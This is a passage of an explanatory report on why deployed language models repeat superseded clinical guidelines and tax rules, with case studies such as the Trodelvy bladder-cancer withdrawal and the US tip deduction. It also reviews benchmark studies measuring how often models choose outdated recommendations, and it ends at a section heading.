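# Keeping expert rules current in deployed language models when guidelines and regulations change

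## How expert rules change and where a deployed model gets them

People now ask large language models questions whose answers are expert rules, such as which drug a clinical guideline recommends or what deduction the tax code allows. Medical societies, tax authorities and legislatures write these rules and keep revising them. When a rule changes, the model's operator (the company, hospital or agency that runs it) has to supply the new version. Until then, the model may keep giving a superseded rule, which is a recommendation or legal provision that its issuer has since changed, replaced or withdrawn.

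The problem is easiest to see in a single revision, that is, one change to one rule between two versions of a document.

### A recommendation that disappeared

Sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy) is a cancer drug that joins an antibody to a chemotherapy agent. In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it accelerated approval for advanced urothelial cancer, the most common type of bladder cancer, in patients who had already received platinum chemotherapy and an immunotherapy drug called a checkpoint inhibitor. Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients on early evidence, and continued approval may depend on a later trial. The early evidence for sacituzumab govitecan came from a trial with no comparison group, in which tumours responded in 27.7% of 112 patients (FDA, 2021).

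The European Association of Urology (EAU) advised doctors to "consider" the drug as a second-line treatment for the same disease in the April 2024 edition of its *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024). The advice appeared twice, once for patients who had received platinum chemotherapy and once for those who had received a newer first-line combination, both times with the strength rating "Weak".

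The larger trial, TROPiCS-04, then found no statistically significant gain over standard chemotherapy in survival or in the time before the cancer progressed. The review *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* reports that deaths linked to neutropenia, a dangerous fall in white blood cells, were also more common among patients on the drug. In October 2024 the manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, announced that it intended to give up the approval for bladder cancer (Healio, *Gilead to withdraw Trodelvy accelerated approval for bladder cancer*, 2024). The FDA's list of cancelled approvals, *Withdrawn*, dates the withdrawal to 22 November 2024.

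The EAU removed its sacituzumab govitecan recommendations in its next edition, according to the summary of changes in EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025), which gives the US withdrawal as the reason. A journal overview of the new edition, *European Association of Urology Guidelines* (2025), went online on 17 March 2025, almost four months after the FDA acted. EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2026) gave the clinical reason a year later, reporting the TROPiCS-04 result alongside the withdrawal.

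A model whose training text ends in the middle of 2024 could suggest sacituzumab govitecan for a patient whose metastatic urothelial cancer has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor. It could support the suggestion with the EAU recommendation, the FDA approval and a response rate of about 27%. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) use this hypothetical case in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* to illustrate what they call an overconfident rationale. The answer would be persuasive because each supporting fact was true when the model learned it, and a doctor can still find the response rate on the FDA's website. But it leaves out the failed trial and the withdrawal, and a reader who didn't already know about them wouldn't notice the omission. The patient could suffer severe neutropenia or diarrhoea from a drug with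 no confirmed survival benefit, and could lose time that could have gone to a better treatment or a clinical trial.

A model can also apply a change too broadly. According to the EAU's summary of changes, the manufacturer withdrew FDA approval "for this product", but the FDA's list cancels only the urothelial indication. Trodelvy has a separate approval for breast cancer. A model that learned "Trodelvy has lost its approval" would therefore wrongly extend the bladder cancer withdrawal to breast cancer.

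### Where the rule in an answer comes from

A deployed model can get a rule from its training, from documents the system looks up, or from the operator's instructions.

A developer trains a model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Knowledge in the weights is whatever the model can state without being given a document. The weights don't store each guideline as a separate entry, so an operator cannot look up the one for sacituzumab govitecan, check its date and delete it.

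The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The evidence suggests that a model can also be out of date on rules that changed before the cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that models answered questions on current guidelines less accurately the more recent the guidelines were, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training text.

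Some direct evidence supports that explanation. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched an open training corpus for the titles of Cochrane's systematic reviews, which are structured summaries of all the research on a medical question. Older reviews tended to turn up more often, because other writers had had longer to cite and discuss them. Models also named specific reviews in their answers, many of them a decade old. In the case of sacituzumab govitecan, writers could correctly describe the drug as approved for urothelial cancer for more than three and a half years. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 would have had only a few months of text from after that period, so a cutoff later than the revision does not guarantee that the model gives the new rule.

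Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to shape how a model responds, and an operator may use it to fit a model to a specialty. It also changes the weights, so the rules learned from the examples go out of date in the same way. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on questions and answers from the 2024 guideline would be teaching it the recommendation the EAU was about to remove.

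Retrieval works differently. For each question the system searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question. An operator can add a new guideline to the store on the day it comes out, with no training at all. The answer then depends on what the store holds and which passages the search returns, and the bladder cancer case shows two ways for this to fail:

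- The FDA's 2021 announcement is still online. A notice of the withdrawal now stands at the top, with the full approval text below it. Retrieval systems commonly cut pages into short passages, and a passage from the middle of this page would present the approval without the notice.
- A removed recommendation leaves little to find. The treatment table in the 2025 pocket guideline, EAU (2025), has no line on sacituzumab govitecan, so a search for the drug's name will match the 2024 table and miss the table that replaced it.

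Secondary literature adds to the difficulty. The 2024 review article *Antibody-drug conjugates combinations in cancer treatment* describes the drug as FDA-approved for both breast and urothelial cancer. Articles like this one rarely get a notice when a rule they report changes, and they appear in both training corpora and document stores.

The system prompt is the operator's set of standing instructions, placed before every conversation. An operator could write there that the model must not suggest sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, and that instruction would be in the model's context whatever the user asked. But somebody has to add the instruction and remove it if the rule changes again. If they forget to remove it, the system prompt will give the model an outdated rule.

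Most deployed systems draw on more than one of these places at once, and correcting a rule in one does not remove the old version from the others. The model's weights are always one of these places, and Vladika and colleagues note that a model given up-to-date text can still use what it learned in training instead. An operator who discovers stale rule-following (a deployed system's use of a superseded rule where the current one applies) therefore has to find out where the old rule came from before choosing a repair.

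### What makes a rule current

Deciding what a system should answer requires a more precise definition of "current" than "in the latest edition", which is roughly what the word has meant so far. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, treat choosing the version that applies to a particular patient or date as a separate challenge from using a revised recommendation correctly. The choice depends on whose rule it is and on the place and date in question.

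It matters who issued a rule because different bodies decide different things. The FDA decides which uses of a drug to approve in the United States, while the EAU advises doctors on treatment. In January 2025, the FDA had already withdrawn its approval of sacituzumab govitecan for this cancer, but the EAU had not yet published the edition of its guideline that dropped the drug. A model that gave only one body's position that month would have misled someone.

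Documents from a single issuer can also conflict. The EAU's summary of changes for 2025 reports an upgraded strength rating for giving nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after bladder surgery. The pocket guideline for the same year still lists the rating as "Weak", as the 2024 booklet did. An operator has to decide which document is authoritative.

The same nivolumab entry shows that rules also differ by place. According to the 2025 booklet, the FDA's approval applies whatever the tumour's level of PD-L1, a protein that doctors measure when choosing immunotherapy, while the European Medicines Agency's approval covers only tumours in which at least 1% of cells express it. A patient whose tumour has no PD-L1 would therefore be covered in Boston but not in Berlin.

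Lung cancer staging shows how the correct rule can depend on the date. Doctors use a manual from the American Joint Committee on Cancer to assign each cancer a stage, which guides treatment. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side. Under the manual's eighth edition, which applied to lung cancer through 2024, this is stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery is an expected option. Under the ninth edition, effective 1 January 2025, it is stage IIIB, and the usual treatment is chemotherapy with radiation, without surgery. A version's effective date is the day from which it applies, and its validity interval runs from that day until the date on which another version replaces it.

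The current rule is the version that governs a given case, which depends on the issuer, jurisdiction and date. It is often the newest document, but not always. A new version may be published before it takes effect. For example, Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper for the lung cancer stage groups that applied only from January 2025. A system that always preferred the latest text could have staged patients wrongly in the meantime. A reviewer who asks whether a surgeon acted properly in 2024 needs the edition that applied then, which is one reason for an operator to keep old versions, record when each was in force, and let searches filter by those dates. A recent article may also just repeat an older rule or report another country's rule.

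### How fast clinical recommendations go out of date

An operator has to do more of this maintenance when the rules change more often. Researchers have measured how often clinical guidance changes, and their results differ partly because they counted different events.

The best-known estimate of how quickly guidelines go out of date comes from Shekelle and colleagues, who examined 17 guidelines from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that they estimated no more than 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and about half were out of date after 5.8 years. They advised issuers to reassess guidelines every three years.

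A guideline may count as outdated while most of its recommendations still stand, so whole guidelines are a coarse unit for measuring change. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* examined individual recommendations in four Spanish guidelines, on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. After roughly four to five years, 25 of the 113 sampled recommendations (22%) potentially needed an update, or about one in twenty per year if spread evenly. The search used to find them returned 39,136 references, of which 69 were key.

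Both of these studies examine when new evidence overtakes a recommendation. For someone running a model, the more relevant moment usually comes later, when the issuer changes the text, because the old recommendation remains the issuer's rule until then. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* comes closer to measuring that. It followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 living guidelines, which their issuers update continually as evidence arrives. The median recommendation lasted 739 days (about two years), but the median for recommendations on interventions was only 354 days. At that rate, a model with a year-old training cutoff would have missed changes to about half of the intervention recommendations that were new at the cutoff. COVID-19 research moved unusually fast, so this rate of change is probably near the upper end of what an operator should expect.

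Guideline panels rely on systematic reviews, whose conclusions also change. Vladika and colleagues identified 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed at some point for 512 of them (a third), most often from "not enough information" to a definite answer. This share is somewhat higher than the 20 to 30% they cite from earlier research, and it excludes the 12,122 reviews in their collection that were never updated.

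A new edition of a guideline tends to make several changes at once. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to extract and check the differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines, and found 1,709 revisions in 308 pairs of versions, an average of between five and six per pair. They sorted the revisions into twelve categories, the largest of which was new recommendations, with 541. Another 75 were outright removals, like that of sacituzumab govitecan, and 73 replaced one recommendation with another. Most of the rest changed part of an existing recommendation, such as the dose, the threshold for treatment, the strength of the advice or the group of patients it covers. A model that gives the old version of one of these may still name the right drug for the right disease and be wrong only about the dose or which patients should get it.

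## Evidence that models repeat superseded clinical recommendations

Partly outdated answers are hard to notice or measure. To test for them, researchers collect recommendations that have changed and ask models about them without supplying documents, so that the answers come from the model's weights. Wrong answers are evidence that a model learned the old rule and still relies on it only if they match that rule more often than chance would explain. Published studies vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

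### Questions built from two editions of a guideline

The most detailed of these tests is TempoMed-Bench, which Guan and colleagues published in May 2026. They began with 23,195 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that had "guideline" in the title or article type. A language model picked out the guidelines from professional societies and linked each one to earlier guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, which gave 3,411 chains. Where the full texts were available, a model compared the newest guideline in a chain with each older one and listed the recommendations that had substantially changed. A separate model checked that both versions concerned the same patients and decision. This left 721 changes, and a model wrote a multiple-choice question about each.

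In one of these questions, a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver asks whether she meets the criteria for obesity. She does not meet them under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, which set the threshold at a BMI of 25. She does under the 2024 guideline, because doctors now confirm excess body fat with a further measure, such as waist circumference, and then look for organ or metabolic problems, regardless of BMI. The answer options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two answers that neither guideline supports, and "I do not know".

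Each question names the guideline and its year, which most doctors and patients wouldn't do. The results therefore measure how well a model recalls a particular edition, which may differ from what it would recommend in ordinary use.

The selection also favours clear reversals. The extraction instructions excluded revisions that only added guidance where the older edition had none, although additions were the largest group when Zeng and colleagues classified revisions. Some pairs may not be successive editions of one guideline. For that reason, Zeng and colleagues rechecked the links before building their own dataset from the same 3,411 chains.

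### How often models chose the old version

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, chose the current one 54.9% of the time and the superseded one 25.3%. The table gives results for eight of the 14 models that Guan and colleagues tested. "No usable answer" combines "I do not know" with responses that matched none of the options. The last column excludes both.

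| Model | Current (%) | Superseded (%) | Both distractors (%) | No usable answer (%) | Superseded, as share of usable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 45.8 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1 | 18.5 | 6.3 | 21.1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 31.6 | 23 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 21 |
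| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 27 |

GPT-4o gave the old recommendation in only 7.6% of all responses, but mainly because it gave no usable answer to nearly half the questions. Its usable answers were out of date about as often as GPT-5's (last column). Across all 14 models, 14% to 28% of usable answers matched the superseded guideline. MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, did no better than general models of similar size.

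These figures are well above what guessing would produce. A model that picked at random among the wrong options would choose the two distractors combined twice as often as the old recommendation. GPT-5 instead chose the old recommendation about five times as often as the two distractors combined, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it almost twice as often.

However, weak distractors may explain part of this gap. In one question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, a distractor describes a fully automated system with no human verification and no risk analysis. A model could reject that option without having learned either guideline, then guess between the old recommendation and the new one. Some of the superseded answers are therefore probably guesses between two sensible options, and fewer probably come from remembering the old guideline than the table suggests. The cause makes no difference to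 the patient, but it matters to an operator trying to decide whether the old rule is in the weights.

### Telling an old answer from a wrong one

Guessing is a more serious problem in *Facts Fade Fast*. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 medical questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. Each model had to reply "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Between 32.0% and 40.6% of the answers, depending on the model, matched the old verdict. They conclude in their abstract that all eight models had memorised outdated knowledge "to some extent".

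A model guessing at random among the three labels would match the old verdict a third of the time on average, and usually between 29% and 37% of the time over 512 questions. Only GPT-4o (39.4%), Mistral 24B (38.7%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) are clearly above that range.

Even those three results have another possible explanation, because some verdicts were more common than others. The old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions. A model that always gave this reply would match 46% of the old verdicts, more than any tested model did, but only 31% of the new ones. A model that favors this reply can therefore look outdated in this test because reviewers used to reach that verdict more often.

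Vladika and colleagues also compared how well each model scored against the old verdicts and against the new ones. They used the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of the questions with that label that it finds. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts, by at most 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new verdicts. All the scores fell between 26 and 37, and random guessing would give about 33, so the models showed little sign of knowing either verdict on these questions.

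Part of the reason may be that the verdicts are harder to recall than guideline text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane reviews and from guidelines, and found accuracy highest on structured guideline recommendations. Reducing a review's conclusion to one of three labels also loses detail. Two annotators checked all 512 labels by hand, but the difference between "not enough information" and "refuted" can still be small.

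The models' explanations are better evidence than the percentages. One question was whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. Cochrane's 2014 review strongly supported their use, while its 2023 review called for further large trials. Mistral 24B replied that probiotics reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review, so its answer is unlikely to be a guess. Vladika and colleagues inspected many answers and report that outdated references were the most common explanation for wrong labels, but they don't give a count.

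Another of their examples shows why a count would help. In 2006, Cochrane found very little direct evidence on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria. By 2019, it found the practice beneficial. Llama 3.3 replied that research does not recommend it. Vladika and colleagues call this answer incorrect and outdated, but it matches neither of Cochrane's conclusions.

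Operators can't rely on citations to reveal an outdated answer either. Across the 16,501 questions in the full MedRevQA collection, Mistral 24B mentioned Cochrane in 783 answers and GPT-4o in two. GPT-4o usually cited unnamed "studies".

### What happens at the training cutoff

Guan and colleagues found that model performance declined gradually, roughly in a straight line, as guidelines became more recent. The training cutoff alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would produce good performance on guidelines from before the cutoff and poor performance on later ones. Vladika and colleagues found something similar in their full collection, where the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the training data ran into 2023.

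The absence of a drop at the cutoff is weaker evidence than the gradual decline. The newer guidelines in TempoMed-Bench date from 2008 to 2026, with an average of fewer than 40 questions per year, and only the last year or two fall after the cutoff of a model like GPT-5. A real drop would be hard to see in so few questions. A model may also get a later guideline right without having read it, because panels usually revise recommendations in response to published trials, which may already be in the training data.

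*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a much sharper effect. The researchers tested several GPT and LLaMA models on 363 multiple-choice questions generated from the differences between two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, dated 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose training data ran past June 2023, all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose data stopped earlier, did significantly worse. The researchers attribute the difference to the date of the training data rather than model size. A June 2026 version, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?*, uses the same 363 questions and reports the same scores of over 90%.

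The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The models with later cutoffs also differed in other ways, and LLaMA-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B. The newer models would probably have done better on any medical exam. A fairer test would include recommendations that stayed the same between the two versions. If the older models did almost as well as the newer ones on those recommendations but much worse on the revised ones, the cutoff would be the likely cause.

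The two findings can be reconciled. Guan and colleagues compared a single model's answers across hundreds of guidelines, while the COVID-19 study compared different models on one guideline that people discussed heavily online. A revision to that guideline would have quickly appeared in a lot of text. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, according to Vladika and colleagues, only about four months after the newer version came out. Some of the changes had probably been public for longer, since the study compared versions 5 and 11 and the society presumably published others in between. A specialist guideline on rectal cancer or radiotherapy checklists would attract far less discussion, and a model might need years of later text before it gave the new recommendation instead of the old one.

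For an operator, then, a cutoff after the revision offers some reassurance only for very prominent rules.

### Why the older rule might come out first

Both research groups attribute the gradual decline to how often older findings appear in the training text. This explanation is hard to check because most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data for its OLMo models, which Vladika and colleagues used for their count of Cochrane titles.

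OLMo 2's training corpus, Dolma, contains about 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The exact name of Cochrane's journal appears in it 144,493 times. When reviews are grouped by publication year, the mean and median number of times their titles appear in the corpus both fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

This count supports the first half of the explanation, that older reviews are more common in the training text. It gives much less support to the second half, that models repeat old conclusions as a result. OLMo 2 is the model trained on this corpus, so it should show this effect if the explanation is right. But it matched the old verdict in only 32.0% of its answers, the lowest share of the eight models and slightly below the rate for random guessing. It also scored 2.9 points higher against the new verdicts than against the old ones.

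When Cochrane updates a review but keeps its title, a search for that title finds mentions of both versions, so the count can't show which conclusion the surrounding text reports. A better test would count statements of the old and new conclusions separately for each question. If the frequency explanation is right, models should give the old conclusion mainly on questions where it appears more often than the new one. The explanation is plausible and fits the decline by year, but none of these studies has shown that it accounts for particular stale answers.

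Vladika and colleagues list other possible causes. Websites often misreport scientific findings, so a model may learn a conclusion that no review reached. Developers also differ in how much weight they give to recent or high-quality text, which might explain why Llama 3.3 did comparatively well on the new verdicts.

### Asking for a rule by its year

Guan and colleagues found that models were less accurate when a question called for the older guideline. They reused the same questions and changed only the year, so that the older guideline became the right source. In the obesity question, for example, they changed "issued in 2024" to "issued in 2022", which made "not obese" the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its earlier level, depending on the model. GPT-5 dropped from 79.7% to 37.7%. If models held on to old recommendations because they had read them so often, one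 might expect them to recall those recommendations more easily than this.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget historical knowledge during training. A model may instead have learned both the old and new recommendations, but not which document or year each belongs to. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the second explanation in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They gave eight models conversations that applied a clinical recommendation, and asked them to identify the recommendation and name its source guideline. The models recognised between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 4% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most (89.6%) and could name the source for 13.2%.

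A model with that kind of memory would respond to "the 2022 guideline" with whichever recommendation it had learned most strongly. For many questions in TempoMed-Bench, that would be the newer one, meaning the latest in its chain, which can date from as early as 2008. A recommendation that old has had well over a decade to spread through the literature, while the one it replaced may come from the early 2000s, when people published less online. Training frequency would then favour the new version for older revisions and the old version for recent ones, which is the pattern operators should worry about. The two findings are therefore compatible, although no study has tested this account directly.

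The design of the questions may also contribute. The model that wrote them built each patient case around a change in guidance and made the newer recommendation the correct answer. The case of the Korean woman includes her waist measurement, diabetes and fatty liver, all of which matter under the 2024 criteria. Changing the year leaves those details in place, so they still point towards the newer answer.

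Guan and colleagues also tested whether models could identify when a recommendation changed. They took chains with exactly two guidelines and turned the old and new recommendations into statements. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked the model whether it agreed with each statement according to the latest guideline in force that year. Ideally, a model would accept the old statement and reject the new one until the year of the revision, and then switch.

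GPT-5 switched at the right point in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models in none. The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the test used 55 pairs of statements and that GPT-5 succeeded on two and GPT-4.1 on one. In 78% of cases, GPT-5's answers changed back and forth between neighbouring years with no recognisable pattern. MedGemma-4B appeared more stable only because it agreed with both statements in every year for over half the pairs.

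These results probably overstate the problem. To match the ideal pattern, a model must accept the old statement in every year before the revision, including years before the old guideline existed. The questions start at 2000 and the earliest old guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001, so every pair includes at least one year for which "no" would be reasonable but would depart from the ideal. Even so, two successes in 55 is very few. An operator who needs to know which rule applied on a past date, for example to review an old case, should not rely on the model's memory.

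### What search tools changed

Guan and colleagues also gave two of the models access to outside information through ToolUniverse, a set of biomedical tools that includes searches of PubMed and FDA data, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and on the versions that asked for the older guideline.

| Model | Search tools | Newer guideline (%) | Older guideline (%) |
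|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The accuracy without tools is higher here than in the main results, where GPT-5 scored 70.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 71.1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably because this comparison leaves out "I do not know" and invalid responses. Removing them from the main results gives 79.8% for GPT-5 and 78.1% for GPT-4.1, almost exactly the figures in the table. If those responses were left out, the table can't show whether a tool changed how often a model failed to answer.

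With ToolUniverse, GPT-5 improved by 5.6 percentage points on newer guidelines and 14.1 on older ones. The other combinations of model and tool helped a little on older guidelines but had little or a negative effect on newer ones. With 721 questions, a change of one or two points could be due to chance. The choice of tool mattered as much as having one, since GPT-5 did better with ToolUniverse but slightly worse with Biomni on the same newer guidelines.

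Guan and colleagues illustrate the reason for the weak results with a question about follow-up for patients with a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The system found the correct Spanish guideline, but a web search also brought in other documents, and the model answered wrongly. They blame conflict between the sources. There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that the model never saw the recommendation. In the search log, the record for the correct guideline contains only the abstract, which describes the disease and recommends treatment by specialist teams but has no follow-up schedule.

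Vladika and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to the prompt for each of their 512 questions. All five models they tested this way improved, by 3.2 to 16.2 points on the F1 score, and Qwen 2.5, the smallest, gained the most. But their scores still only reached 35 to 42. In both studies, models with access to current literature gave fewer wrong answers but still gave many.

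### Tests on a recently revised guideline

None of these results come from the newest models. GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in TempoMed-Bench, dates from August 2025. Zeng and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 models, but their main experiment supplied the new guideline text, so it measures how well a model uses a revision rather than whether the model has learned it. In another benchmark, from *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations, but Guan and colleagues point out that the outdated recommendations were invented for the test.

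A more direct approach is to check whether widely used chatbots follow one guideline that has just changed. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2026, does this with the 2025 guidelines of the American Society of Regional Anesthesia and Pain Medicine (ASRA). These cover patients who take drugs to prevent blood clots and need regional anaesthesia, such as an injection near the spine. The doctor has to stop the drug long enough beforehand for the body to clear it, because injecting too early can lead to severe complications.

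ChatGPT's answers agreed with the 2025 guidelines in 64% of evaluations and Gemini's in 62%, but their errors posed different risks to patients. ChatGPT gave a waiting time shorter than the guideline's in 20% of evaluations and no specific time in another 16%. It never recommended waiting too long. Gemini made dangerous errors less often (12%) and usually gave a specific time, but 22% of its recommendations were too conservative.

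These figures show that both chatbots often departed from a current guideline, but not whether they were following the previous one, because the researchers classified each error as dangerous, conservative or an omission. Finding out would require comparing each wrong answer with the waiting time in the earlier edition. If ChatGPT's short waiting times matched the old figures, the cause would be a missed revision, and supplying the new guideline might correct the errors. If they matched neither edition, the model would have a more general problem with drug timing, which updating the rules alone might not fix.

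## Evidence of outdated answers on tax and law

Doctors usually want the newest guideline, but tax advisers and lawyers need old versions much more often because a legal rule generally still applies to events that happened while it was in force, even after the legislature has replaced it. For example, a company that files a late return for 2018 owes tax at the 2018 rate.

France's standard corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, according to *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026). All five rates appeared in article 219 of the tax code, and each replaced the last on a fixed date. A tax rate can therefore be right one day and wrong the next, whereas a clinical recommendation usually weakens over years as evidence builds up. Articles in the main French tax code also change often, with an average of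 between five and six versions each, and article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94.

A model can therefore apply law from the wrong date in two ways. It can apply a repealed rule to new facts, for example by taxing this year's profit at 33⅓%, or it can apply a new rule to old facts and tax the 2018 profit at 25%. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, call these errors "post-cutoff staleness" and "recency bias". Correcting one can cause the other, since an instruction always to use the latest law would fix the answer about this year but make the answer about 2018 wrong.

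### The US deduction for tips

On 4 July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act created a US federal tax deduction for tips. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published the terms ten days later in a fact sheet, *One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). From 2025 through 2028, people in occupations that customarily receive tips may deduct up to $25,000 a year. The deduction shrinks once income passes $150,000, or $300,000 for couples who file jointly.

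Those dates make the rule hard for a model to state correctly. The act became law in July 2025 but covers tips from the whole year, and the deduction will lapse after 2028 unless Congress extends it. The answer "There is no deduction for tips" is therefore correct for tips earned in 2024, wrong for 2025 through 2028 and, under the current text, correct again for 2029.

Lauren Cooper, an accounting professor, asked ChatGPT whether she had to pay taxes on tip income. She describes the reply in West Virginia University's *WVU expert details important considerations for taxpayers using AI for tax preparation*, dated 31 March 2026. ChatGPT told her that some policymakers had proposed ending taxes on tips, but that "no federal law currently makes tip income tax-free" and that tips remained taxable "as of the 2026 filing season". The act that created a deduction for tips was almost nine months old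 when the article appeared. In January, the IRS had told workers in *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* (2026) that they could start claiming the deduction that season.

Parts of the reply are literally true. Tips above the cap remain taxable, and the deduction does not reduce Social Security and Medicare taxes, according to a law firm's memo, *No Income Taxes on Qualified Tips* by Mayer, Tsyn and Hall (2026). But the reply presented the change as only a proposal and left out the deduction, which is what a waiter asking this question needs to know. Someone who could deduct $10,000 of tips, all of it otherwise taxed at 12%, would overpay by $1,200 by not claiming the deduction. The mention of the 2026 filing season makes the answer look recently checked, but the model may only have been given the date, without any of this year's law.

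In this exchange, ChatGPT gave an outdated answer to a plainly worded question months after the law changed, but one exchange doesn't show how often that happens. Cooper does not report which model answered, whether it searched the web, or whether asking again produced the same reply. Whether it searched matters most for fixing the problem, because that would help show whether the old rule came from the model's weights or from an old web page. Cooper also mentions a study in which she and a co-author found ChatGPT less accurate on recent changes in tax law, but the release gives no figures. In the same study, ChatGPT was also less accurate on complex scenarios and on questions that depend on a taxpayer's circumstances, so outdated rules are only one of several causes of wrong tax answers.

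### What NerdWallet found in 63 transcripts

The personal finance company NerdWallet ran a larger but still informal test. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes how three staff members each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, which produced 63 transcripts. They used the default version of each chatbot, as most people would. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax preparers. The other four were open-ended, and the testers asked them while playing fictional taxpayers with prepared life stories.

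All three chatbots got nearly everything right on the quiz. The open-ended questions produced more errors, and three of them could come from outdated rules:

- A chatbot said that a tax credit for electric vehicles was still available for the fictional taxpayer's new Tesla, when it no longer was. This is the clearest case, because the answer matches a rule that used to exist.
- A chatbot said that none of $10,000 in overtime pay was deductible. That was true before the 2025 act, which created a deduction for overtime as well as tips.
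- A chatbot gave a standard deduction (the amount most people can subtract from their income without listing expenses) that was wrong by nearly $3,000. It may have been an earlier year's figure, but Woock does not print the number, so readers cannot compare it with past years.

The overtime example also shows how hard it is to grade such answers. Woock states that the $10,000 is deductible. According to the IRS fact sheet, only the part of overtime pay that exceeds the regular rate is deductible, such as the "half" in time-and-a-half. The chatbot's answer was wrong either way, but if the $10,000 was the taxpayer's total pay for those hours at time-and-a-half, only about $3,333 would qualify and Woock's correction would be wrong too.

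Other errors did not come from outdated law, so supplying this year's tax code would not correct them. Chatbots told the fictional taxpayers to file in the wrong state, apparently because they had picked up the location of a tester's internet connection or confused the state of a college with the state of a summer job. They assumed that people were filing alone. They also ranked tax software differently for testers who typed identical prompts.

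NerdWallet's review shows that outdated answers appeared in ordinary use in 2026, alongside other mistakes that a user could easily confuse with them. It gives no rate for outdated answers because NerdWallet did not count them separately.

### Old rules on official pages

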